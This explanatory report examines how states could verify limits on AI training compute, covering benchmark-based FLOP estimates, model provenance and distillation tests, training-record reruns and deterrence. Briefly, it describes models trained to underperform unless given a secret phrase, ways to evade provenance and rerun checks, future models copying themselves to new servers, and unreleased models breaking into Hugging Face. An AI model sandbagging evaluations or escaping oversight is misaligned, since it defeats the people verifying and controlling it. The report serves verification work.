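T is the number of tokens in the answer, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants. L measures how badly the model predicts each token, and falls slowly as computation grows. With a standard estimate of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. The steepest part of the curve then rises by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in computation, close to what Denain found on GPQA Diamond.

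How accurately a verifier can estimate training computation from a test score depends on where the score falls. Where scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in computation, an error of 5 points changes the estimate by a factor of 2.6. Between 90 and 95 percent, the same 5 points correspond to a factor of about 90. The verifier therefore needs tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, but Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks become too easy within months or years.

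### One scale for many tests

The single capability score that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks helps with this problem. To calculate it, they assumed that:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that have scores on benchmarks from both sets. On the resulting capability scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 is at 1.60, xAI's Grok 4 at 2.51 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65.

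The scale uses no information about computation. Ho and colleagues relate the two afterwards, with the formula that gave their estimate of yearly efficiency gains. For two models made with equally good methods and data, it can be reversed:

ratio of training FLOP = e^(difference in capability ÷ k)

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were leading models released a month apart, and Ho and colleagues report that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training computation as Grok 4. With the same k of 0.168, the reversed formula would estimate from GPT-5's lead of 0.14 that it used 2.3 times as much, which is wrong by a factor of more than 11.

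Epoch AI maintains a newer version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its statistical method last changed on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90 percent interval. Those two models are 0.84 apart on the older scale, so a tenfold increase in computation should be worth roughly 9 index points.

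The score is also uncertain. Before the November change, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of 3 points changes the estimated FLOP by a factor of about 2, so the index could not reliably distinguish a run just under a threshold from one that used twice as much computation. Baker and colleagues likewise note that small differences in computation tend to produce small differences in performance.

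Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organization estimates training computation from benchmark scores when a developer discloses little else. For each benchmark, analysts fit an S-shaped curve to models whose computation they know, then read off the computation that matches the new model's score. They may fit the curve only to models of similar efficiency, and they also use whatever they know about the developer's hardware. Epoch AI checks the results by holding back some of the scores, but it does not give a typical error. Its database grades estimates of all kinds as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. A verifier would need a better-tested error rate before accusing a state on the basis of a score.

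### Better methods and better data

A verifier who fits the curve to last year's models will overestimate the computation used to train this year's. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of yearly progress implies a 6-fold overestimate, within a range of 1- to 50-fold. They also looked for later models that had matched earlier ones with less computation, and found yearly reductions of 2- to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They consider this method unreliable because it uses so few models.

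This error works against honest developers, because a model trained with efficient methods looks the same as one trained in an illegal run. It can also protect a violator, since an operator with inefficient methods could exceed the limit and still produce a model with an unremarkable score.

Data has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion weights, scores 121.0. Meta's Llama 3, released the same week with 70 billion weights, scores 122.6. Better training data is a likely reason the smaller model scores nearly as high, although the two models differ in other ways.

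Developers can also choose data that resembles the test questions, which raises scores more than it raises general ability. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which leading developers publish results with benchmarks for which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 more capable on the first group. The difference could easily be chance, but if real, it would be enough to double the estimated computation.

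### Learning from other models

Training a model on a stronger one's output, as with DistilBERT, is called distillation. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main calculation because the computation used in the final training run no longer explains what such a model can do. But developers often don't say whether they used distillation. Ho and colleagues think even OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, may have learned partly from the company's GPT-4.5. A verifier who inferred 10^26 FLOP from a model's score might be measuring the computation used to train the stronger model, and would have to trace which models it learned from to find out.

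Developers can also build on earlier training without distillation. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that could produce a leading model while staying below a compute threshold. They include fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation. It suggests a lower threshold for expanded models, which in the European Union would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. But a verifier would have to know how the developer made the model to apply the lower threshold.

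### Computation spent while answering

The same model can score higher if it has time to reason at length, try several approaches and correct its mistakes. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, approximates this trade-off as:

effective compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The inference multiplier is how many times more computation the model spends on its answers, and m is roughly between 1 and 2. With m = 2, 100 times more inference acts like 10 times more training, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. With m = 1, it could perform like one trained with 10^27. But most individual techniques can replace at most a factor of 10 to 100 of training computation, and some tasks are too complex for a small model however long it runs.

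In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 use far more tokens than testers usually allow, and measured the effect.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
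| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Some of the gains come from retrying, because the models could submit many answers and needed only one to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. No single correction for inference would suit all five tests, since using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench.

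A verifier can reduce this problem by giving every model the same budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for comparing generations of models. Epoch AI's index instead uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, according to *Included benchmarks*. That is sensible for measuring the best a model can do, but a training estimate based on those scores would also reflect inference. *Beyond Training* finds no existing rule that attaches an obligation to inference, so a high score that comes from long reasoning would not show a breach.

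### From one score to a range of FLOP

Suppose a new model gets a score that last year's models needed 10^26 FLOP of training to reach. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. An estimate read directly from the curve of scores against training computation would put the new model at ten times that threshold.

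The table lists the corrections a verifier would have to consider. The range for reusing another model is based on the savings from model expansion, because there is no comparable figure for distillation. Each middle value is halfway along its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of error | Divide the estimate by | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 3 index points either way | 0.5 to 2.1 | 1 |
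| One year of better methods and data | 1 to 50 | 7 |
| Reuse of another model | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Up to 100 times more inference, with m = 2 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Dividing 10^26 by all the middle values gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. All four errors are unlikely to be extreme at once, so multiplying the ends of the ranges together would exaggerate the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, and each range covers 90 percent of cases, the usual method is to add the squares of their logarithmic half-widths and take the square root. The combined error is then a factor of about 12 either way:

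estimated training computation = 1.8 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The legal threshold lies inside this range, well above the middle estimate. Testing every model with the same inference budget would remove the last row of the table and change the range to between 7.6 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^25, which still includes the threshold.

The entire original range would lie above 10^25 FLOP only if the direct reading were at least about 5.5 × 10^27. To produce that reading, the model would have to score about 25 index points higher than last year's models trained with 10^25 FLOP. This is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released nearly two and a half years apart. These ranges are rough, but narrowing them a little would not reveal an ordinary violation.

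### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

The largest uncertainty in the table comes from better methods and data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) avoids much of this uncertainty by testing factual recall instead of reasoning. A model can't infer the year in which an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the fact in its weights. Earlier studies found that each weight holds about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so a model that recalls more rare facts should have more weights.

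Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 201 models. Among 93 open models of known size, the score rose about 16 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Li then predicted each model's size from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 90 percent of predictions should be within a factor of 3.2. Newer models did not store noticeably more facts per weight than older ones of the same size, so this measure should go out of date more slowly than a test of reasoning.

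These are errors in the number of weights, though, not in FLOP. Epoch AI gives the usual rule for converting one into the other when a model reads its training text once:

training FLOP = 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

Many models use only some of their weights for each token. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, for example, has 397 billion weights but uses 17 billion at a time. Li finds that knowledge depends more on the total number of weights, while computation depends on the weights in use. Suppose a model appears to have a trillion weights and the verifier somehow knows that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 9 × 10^25 FLOP if the model uses all its weights, or 4.5 × 10^24 if it uses a twentieth of them. Li's error, a factor of 3.2 either way, widens the range to between 1.4 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^26, which again includes the legal threshold.

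Inference affects this test too. Letting models think before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, but it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 17.3, enough to make the model look 12 times larger. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that a model's recall depends on both its size and how often a topic appears in its training data. An operator might therefore make a model look smaller by removing obscure facts from the data, perhaps with little effect on its reasoning.

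Refusals similarly lower the estimates. Li's method puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion weights and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. Opus 4.8 refuses to answer far more often, and the test counts a refusal as not knowing. Li therefore does not think the models shrank, and treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

### Why a low score proves little

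Any test gives only a lower bound on capability, because the tester may have written poor instructions or stopped too early. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. The operator may also want the model to fail, and could train it to answer badly unless the question contained a secret phrase. A verifier who didn't know the phrase would see only a weak model.

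A high score is harder to fake if the questions are new to the model. It shows that the model is at least that capable, but not that its training used at least the corresponding amount of computation. Better methods, help from another model or longer reasoning could produce the same score with less training computation.

A surprisingly high score would still justify asking how the operator trained the model. The verifier could check the answer by rerunning parts of the training from saved copies of the model. If the operator refused to supply those copies, that would be a better reason for suspicion than the score alone.

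## Tracing where a finished model came from

The developer of a capable model may have used very little computation, because developers can start from someone else's work. They can train a model from scratch, modify a copy of an existing one, or train it on another model's outputs (distillation). If a capable model was trained from scratch, its developer probably carried out a large training run. If it is a modified copy, most of the computation may have happened in an earlier, legal run. If it was distilled, the only large run may have been the one that trained the stronger model, called the teacher, which may belong to another company or country.

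Distillation can take little compute. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 1,000 worked answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 39.8 to 53.4 percent. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 10^17 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the strictest proposed limit.

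Modifying a copy can take a lot of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model, is a modified copy of Code Llama, itself a modified copy of Meta's Llama 2. The two rounds of further training together used about 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2's own training. An agreement could count this training separately or add it to the original model's training, but if it adds them, a verifier has to know which model the operator started from.

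### Comparing weights

The most reliable tests need the weights of both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from different random weights. Each layer of a model contains many hidden units, small calculations that feed into the next layer. The random starting weights determine the order of these units, which doesn't affect the model's output. Further training changes the units but not their order, so a modified copy has similar units in the same positions as the original.

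The test has four steps:

1. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
2. Measure how well the positions of the paired units agree, using a rank correlation, r.
3. Convert r into a p-value, the chance that two independent models would agree at least this well. This chance is known exactly, because every order is equally likely for independent models.
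4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units. r is 1 if every unit matches the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the order is random.

Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs drawn from 21 models, and their test identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and Llemma, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

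An owner could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that matches the units of two models twice, using a different set of internal signals each time, and checks whether the matches agree. An owner would probably have to shuffle both sets together. The test doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread much as p-values should be. It still recognised a copy of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its main processing layers from scratch.

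Under an AI agreement, an operator might have more reason to invent a link to an open model than to hide one. If inspectors asked about a surprisingly capable model, the operator could claim to have only adapted an open one. A weights test could reveal that the link was false. But a genuine link would not show that the operator had done little training of its own, since Llemma's link to Llama 2 was still clear after a great deal of further training. An operator could therefore start an illegal run from an open model and truthfully name its origin.

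The weights test doesn't detect distillation, because a model can learn from another's answers while starting from its own random weights.

### Comparing answers

Owners often keep their weights secret, so a verifier may only be able to query the model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its possible source the same short prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares this rate with how often the suspect model agrees with a set of control models.

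Suppose a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent on 40 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the gap is four standard errors and the p-value is about 0.00003. The test reports a link only if the suspect agrees with its alleged parent more often than with any control, and the p-value threshold is lower when there are more controls.

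In tests on two collections with more than 600 models in total, each with at most 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the links the method reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the reported links were real.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, trace models by their unusual mistakes instead. They select 40 questions from a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, choosing ones that the original model confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They ask the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders. The match score is the share of the 160 answers that match the original model's.

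When set to wrongly link 1 percent of unrelated pairs, this test found 87.8 percent of the related ones. Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4 percent in the same comparison, where models often received their prompts in different formats. When the formats matched, the best of the four older methods found 81.6 percent and Stemma found 89.8 percent.

If a verifier has no particular parent model in mind and compares one suspect with 500 unrelated models, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about five false matches. Neither study tested a model that its owner had altered to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues warn that an owner could change a model's answers to a public set of questions, and suggest using private questions instead.

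### Traces of the training order

Models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to identify copies. The original developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of many training passages, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the passages' positions in the original run. Because the developer shuffled the passages at random, an independent model's probabilities could correlate with their order only by chance, even if it had trained on the same text.

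The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test can use a million passages. A correlation of 0.01 across that many would give a p-value of roughly 10^-23. Among more than 40 modified copies of open models, all but six had p-values of about 10^-8 or less. The three with the highest p-values had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The test also found an error in a published model's documentation. The developer, EleutherAI, says it trained the model on a version of a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the model's memorization matches the data order of the version that contained them.

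A verifier could not run this test alone, because the test requires the original developer's training data and the order in which it was used. Developers may refuse to reveal all of that. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Signs of distillation

Rawat and colleagues look for distillation by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how badly each version predicts them, which is called the loss:

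score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

If the later version learned from one of these teachers, that teacher's answers should have the highest score. When the true teacher was among four candidates, the method identified it for all 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder. The method detected distillation in 13 of the 19. The researchers then removed the true teacher from the list to test whether the method would wrongly identify another candidate. It produced no false positives when they had calibrated it on other models with the same teacher, but five when the calibration included no models with that teacher.

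The method also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the models they tested. Companies that sell access to closed models may show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which model another was distilled from, using only the text that the models produce now. The method counts short grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb, and checks whether the suspect model's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. It correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of 12 public models that other developers had trained further after distillation. In controlled tests,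 it detected 18 of 19 distilled models with mathematics questions and 15 of 19 with conversation, with no false accusations in either.

Those results are promising, but later training can erase the patterns, and closely related teachers are hard to tell apart. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that failing to detect distillation doesn't show that none took place. They have not yet tested models whose owners tried to evade detection.

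A teacher's owner can make distillation easier to prove by adding a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a test detected the watermark in about 80 percent of texts from models distilled from a watermarked teacher and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 1.4 percent of texts from the control models. The owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the teacher's answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that rewriting the teacher's text or giving the student more training weakens this kind of evidence.

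### Training records and partial reruns

These tests can link two models, but they don't measure how much computation went into either. A training record can show this for a particular run. Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that operators save checkpoints of a model's weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings and data order. The verifier would then rerun only selected segments between checkpoints. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already described a similar check, in which the operator commits to its data in advance through digital fingerprints and later reveals only the data needed for the selected segments.

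A rerun never matches exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), therefore compare the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved:

reproduction error = distance between rerun and recorded end weights ÷ distance between recorded start and end weights

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP is divided into 10,000 equal segments. Checking 30 of them at random would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a month on 290 H100s. If a tenth of the segments were false, the checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If only one were false, the chance would fall to 0.3 percent, and an operator could use that one segment to switch to a model trained elsewhere. The method in the 2023 paper also includes checks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's performance, which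 should make such a switch easier to spot.

Shavit notes that later papers showed how to fool proof-of-learning, an earlier version of this idea meant to prove who had trained a model. *SciCheck* (2026) makes cheating harder by choosing the segments using random numbers generated only after the operator has committed to its checkpoints. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem.

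Reruns also expose valuable code and data, so they would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Even a genuine record covers only the run it describes. An operator could secretly train a large model, use it to generate training data, and then train a smaller model on that data at a declared site. The record of the smaller run would pass every check.

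### What outsiders could prove about DeepSeek

Recent disputes between AI companies show how hard it is for outsiders to prove distillation. Rawat and colleagues cite a February 2026 Reuters report about a memo in which OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling American models. They also cite a statement by Anthropic on distillation attacks, and an NBC News report in which Google said attackers had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone its Gemini chatbot.

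According to Rawat and colleagues, companies mainly detect such attempts from their own records, including details of requests and links between internet addresses. Outsiders can't check these records without the companies' help. The records may show that somebody collected a model's answers, but they don't show that anybody trained a model on those answers.

Rawat and colleagues applied their own test to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team, both ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. R1 also showed a strong preference for some of the unusual characters that appear in o1's writing. This is consistent with OpenAI's accusation, but the researchers call their results preliminary and not enough for a definite conclusion. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

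The same test ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three models may have learned from o1. The result may also have come from a poor comparison, because the researchers had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS and used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Either way, an outsider could not safely infer from the resemblance which company had copied from which.

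A stronger case would combine a company's records with a test of the suspect model. In a dispute between states, however, the records would probably come from the accuser's own companies, so the other side would have reason to question them.

### What a link says about the computation

Provenance tests are much better at linking known models than at showing how much computation an operator used, or where and when. If a test confirmed that a model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the verifier would have reason to lower its estimate of the owner's computation, but would not know by how much. The link would also show that this part of the training happened after R1 existed, but not which data centre was used.

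A model trained at a hidden site poses a more basic problem, because the verifier has no copy of it to compare with other models. If the operator released only a distilled or modified version, that version might match no known model, and the verifier could not tell whether it came from a secret model or had been trained from scratch. If the hidden model later leaked, the verifier could test whether the released model derived from it, much as Zhu and colleagues traced Miqu-70B to Llama 2.

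## Whether an agreement can rest on evidence found after training

Benchmark scores and provenance tests need a finished model, so they come too late to stop the run that produced it. An agreement that relied on them would have to deter violations with the threat of punishment. That could work if a violator expected to be caught and to suffer for it, and gained little from the model in the meantime.

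### What a verifier can still stop

The table lists the stages of a violation in order. The timings are rough and assume a new site and a 100-day run.

| Stage | Usual timing | Evidence | What a verifier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment orders | Two years or more before training | Transformer and turbine sales, grid applications | Ask what the equipment is for |
| Construction | Up to two years before | Satellite images, permits | Inspect before the chips arrive |
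| Powering up | Weeks or months before | Heat, steam, electricity records | Inspect, install meters |
| Training | Days 1 to 100 | Rhythm in power use | Stop the run |
| Internal use | Months afterwards, or indefinitely | Staff, training records | Restrict use, punish |
| Release | Last, or never | Benchmarks, provenance tests | Punish, warn others |

Early evidence leaves a verifier the most options but is the weakest proof of a violation. Ordering an electrical transformer does not violate a limit on training, and a data centre does not violate one until it runs a forbidden job. An operator who puts chips into an existing building also skips the first two stages, which may cut the warning time from years to months.

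Even catching a run in progress can be too late. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 H100s passes on the third day. An inspector who arrived on day 30 would find a model trained with ten times that limit. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, an inspector who reached a site with 100,000 H100s on day 30 could stop the run at about a tenth of the limit. But the operator might keep a copy of the partly trained model and continue training it elsewhere.

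The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system that would apply before training. Developers would notify their government or an international body of any large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before granting access. This could work for developers who rent computing power, but a state that owned its data centre would be checking itself.

### The deterrence calculation

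The case for relying on punishment is that cheating does not pay if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that other states discover the violation, F is what the violator loses from the penalty, and G is what it gains from the model. If the gain is 100 and the chance of discovery is 50 percent, the loss must be more than 200. If the chance is 10 percent, the loss must be more than 1,000.

This formula assumes that the violator keeps the model. If the verifier can stop the run, the violator gains only when nobody notices, and the condition becomes:

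p × F > (1 − p) × G

The table gives the smallest penalty that would deter a violator with a gain of 100.

| Chance of discovery | Verifier stops the run | Violator keeps the model | Violator keeps the model, and states punish only half the violations they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 111 | 222 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 20% | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Stopping the run always lowers the necessary penalty by 100, the value of the gain. This reduces the penalty tenfold when discovery is likely, but matters little when discovery is unlikely, because the penalty then has to be very large either way.

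False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a state that might suffer anyway has less reason to comply. If a is the chance that others punish an innocent state, the first condition becomes:

(p − a) × F > G

With p at 50 percent and a at 20 percent, the penalty must exceed 333 instead of 200. This is a serious problem when benchmark scores are the evidence, because a model trained within the limit can score as well as one trained far above it.

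### Whether states would carry out the penalty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would enforce its limits with sanctions and visa bans, and by disrupting a violator's project if necessary. Barnett adds that extreme cases might require military force, and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also act against a violator.

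That argument is more convincing before training than after it. Sanctions or force can prevent a model from existing, but once it exists they cost just as much and may not remove it, so the threat to use them is harder to believe. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It had lifted the sanctions by the end of 2001, and both countries kept their weapons.

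The model may also protect its owner, since rivals might hesitate to punish a state at all if the model gave it better weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose the penalty for a violation would normally be 300, but having the model reduces it to 150. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty falls from 150 to 75, which is less than the gain of 100.

Slow discovery weakens deterrence even when discovery is certain and other states can end the model's use. If a model is worth 10 a month to the violator, three months of use bring in 30 and two years bring in 240. A penalty of 100 would deter the violator if states usually found such models within three months, but not if they took two years.

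The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else. If deterrence leaves each of ten states with a 2 percent chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one of them cheats is still 18 percent. States might accept that risk for violations whose damage they could repair, but not for one that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

### Why a finished model is hard to take back

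Barnett's main argument against waiting is that a model trained on 10,000 chips or more can run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, draws roughly 20 kW and is too small to require registration even under the strictest proposal. A violator that lost its entire training site could therefore keep using the model.

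Copying the weights is also quick. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes. A verifier who found a hidden site a day after training ended could not know how many copies had already left.

A state also could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof records of the whole training process would not prove deletion, because someone might have reconstructed the weights from physical signals the chips gave off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside spy.

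This problem also makes sanctions less useful. States normally offer to lift sanctions when the violation ends, but here nobody could confirm that it had ended. A violator would have little reason to delete the model if rivals would keep the sanctions in place anyway.

Barnett recommends that when a dangerous new model appears, states at least monitor what its developer runs and watch for leaks of the weights. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. But the security would have to be in place before training finished, so this approach suits a declared project much better than one that inspectors discover later.

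### Which harms late discovery can limit

Barnett's objection is decisive for models that are dangerous even in a few copies. A model that could carry out AI research might develop better training methods and use them to build more capable successors without another large training run. Some future models might be able to obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers without human help. If the weights of a dangerous model were public, anyone with a small cluster could use it. In all three cases, punishing the developer would do little to reduce the danger.

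Evidence found after training is more useful when the harm depends on running many copies of the model. If each copy needs 16 chips, a site with 100,000 H100s could run about 6,000 copies at once, while an unregistered cluster could run one. If a state wanted the model to replace thousands of analysts or programmers, other states could remove most of the benefit by shutting down or monitoring its large sites.

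Once other states knew that a rival had a model good at hacking, they could also prepare by fixing security flaws in their own software, and they might relax their own limits to avoid falling behind. Discovering one illegal training run would justify inspections that could prevent a larger one. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they could not easily confirm that they had succeeded.

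Evidence found after training can therefore support an agreement that aims to keep rivals roughly equal, but it is a poor basis for one that aims to prevent the first catastrophically dangerous model. States may not be able to choose between these aims case by case, because nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clear signs of danger.

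### Models that nobody outside can test

Companies never release some models and release others only after months of internal use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025).

The gap in capability between internal and public models may now be large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep the strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

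Anthropic had described one such model in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees used it heavily for coding, autonomous work and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it did not intend to release. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the gain was smaller than the one between two of the company's models earlier in the year.

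Testing a model requires either its weights or a way to query it, so tests based on public releases miss unreleased models. A verifier who tested only a company's public models would underestimate what the company could do, and might examine the wrong training run. An agreement that relied on such tests would also give developers a reason not to release their strongest models.

An unreleased model may still do something that outsiders notice. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But Anthropic chose to publish the proof and OpenAI disclosed the break-in, whereas a state that had broken an agreement would presumably keep such events secret.

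The people who work with a model may be a better source of evidence than any test. Mills learned about the unreleased models from people, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well for verification in general. But staff in a secret state project would risk much more by speaking out. For declared developers, Barnett suggests mandatory reports on capabilities and incidents, and possibly inspectors based permanently at the company. Pistillo notes that California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

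### Nuclear tests and nuclear material

Nuclear arms control includes one system that detects a completed act and another that is meant to detect preparations in time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, bans nuclear explosions. Its sensors detect shock waves and radioactive particles or gases, so they can reveal a test only after it has happened.

Late detection is acceptable under a nuclear test ban because all but the smallest explosions are hard to hide. A single test also does not give a state an arsenal, so other countries still have time to respond. The end of a training run, by contrast, sends out no signal, and the finished model is ready to copy.

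By contrast, the IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards agreement aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material in time and to deter it "by the risk of early detection". The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

The agency then estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The last column gives the agency's detection goals for states where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

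| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals are least strict where the danger is greatest. A well-prepared state could finish making bomb parts from plutonium metal two or three weeks before inspectors were due to notice that the metal was missing, so setting a deadline does not ensure that detection comes in time.

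Safeguards are still the better model for a limit on training, because they are meant to prevent the finished product. The compute threshold would replace the significant quantity, and the time a site needs to reach that threshold would replace the conversion time. The verifier should assume, as the IAEA does, that the violator has everything else ready, which here means the data and the training program.

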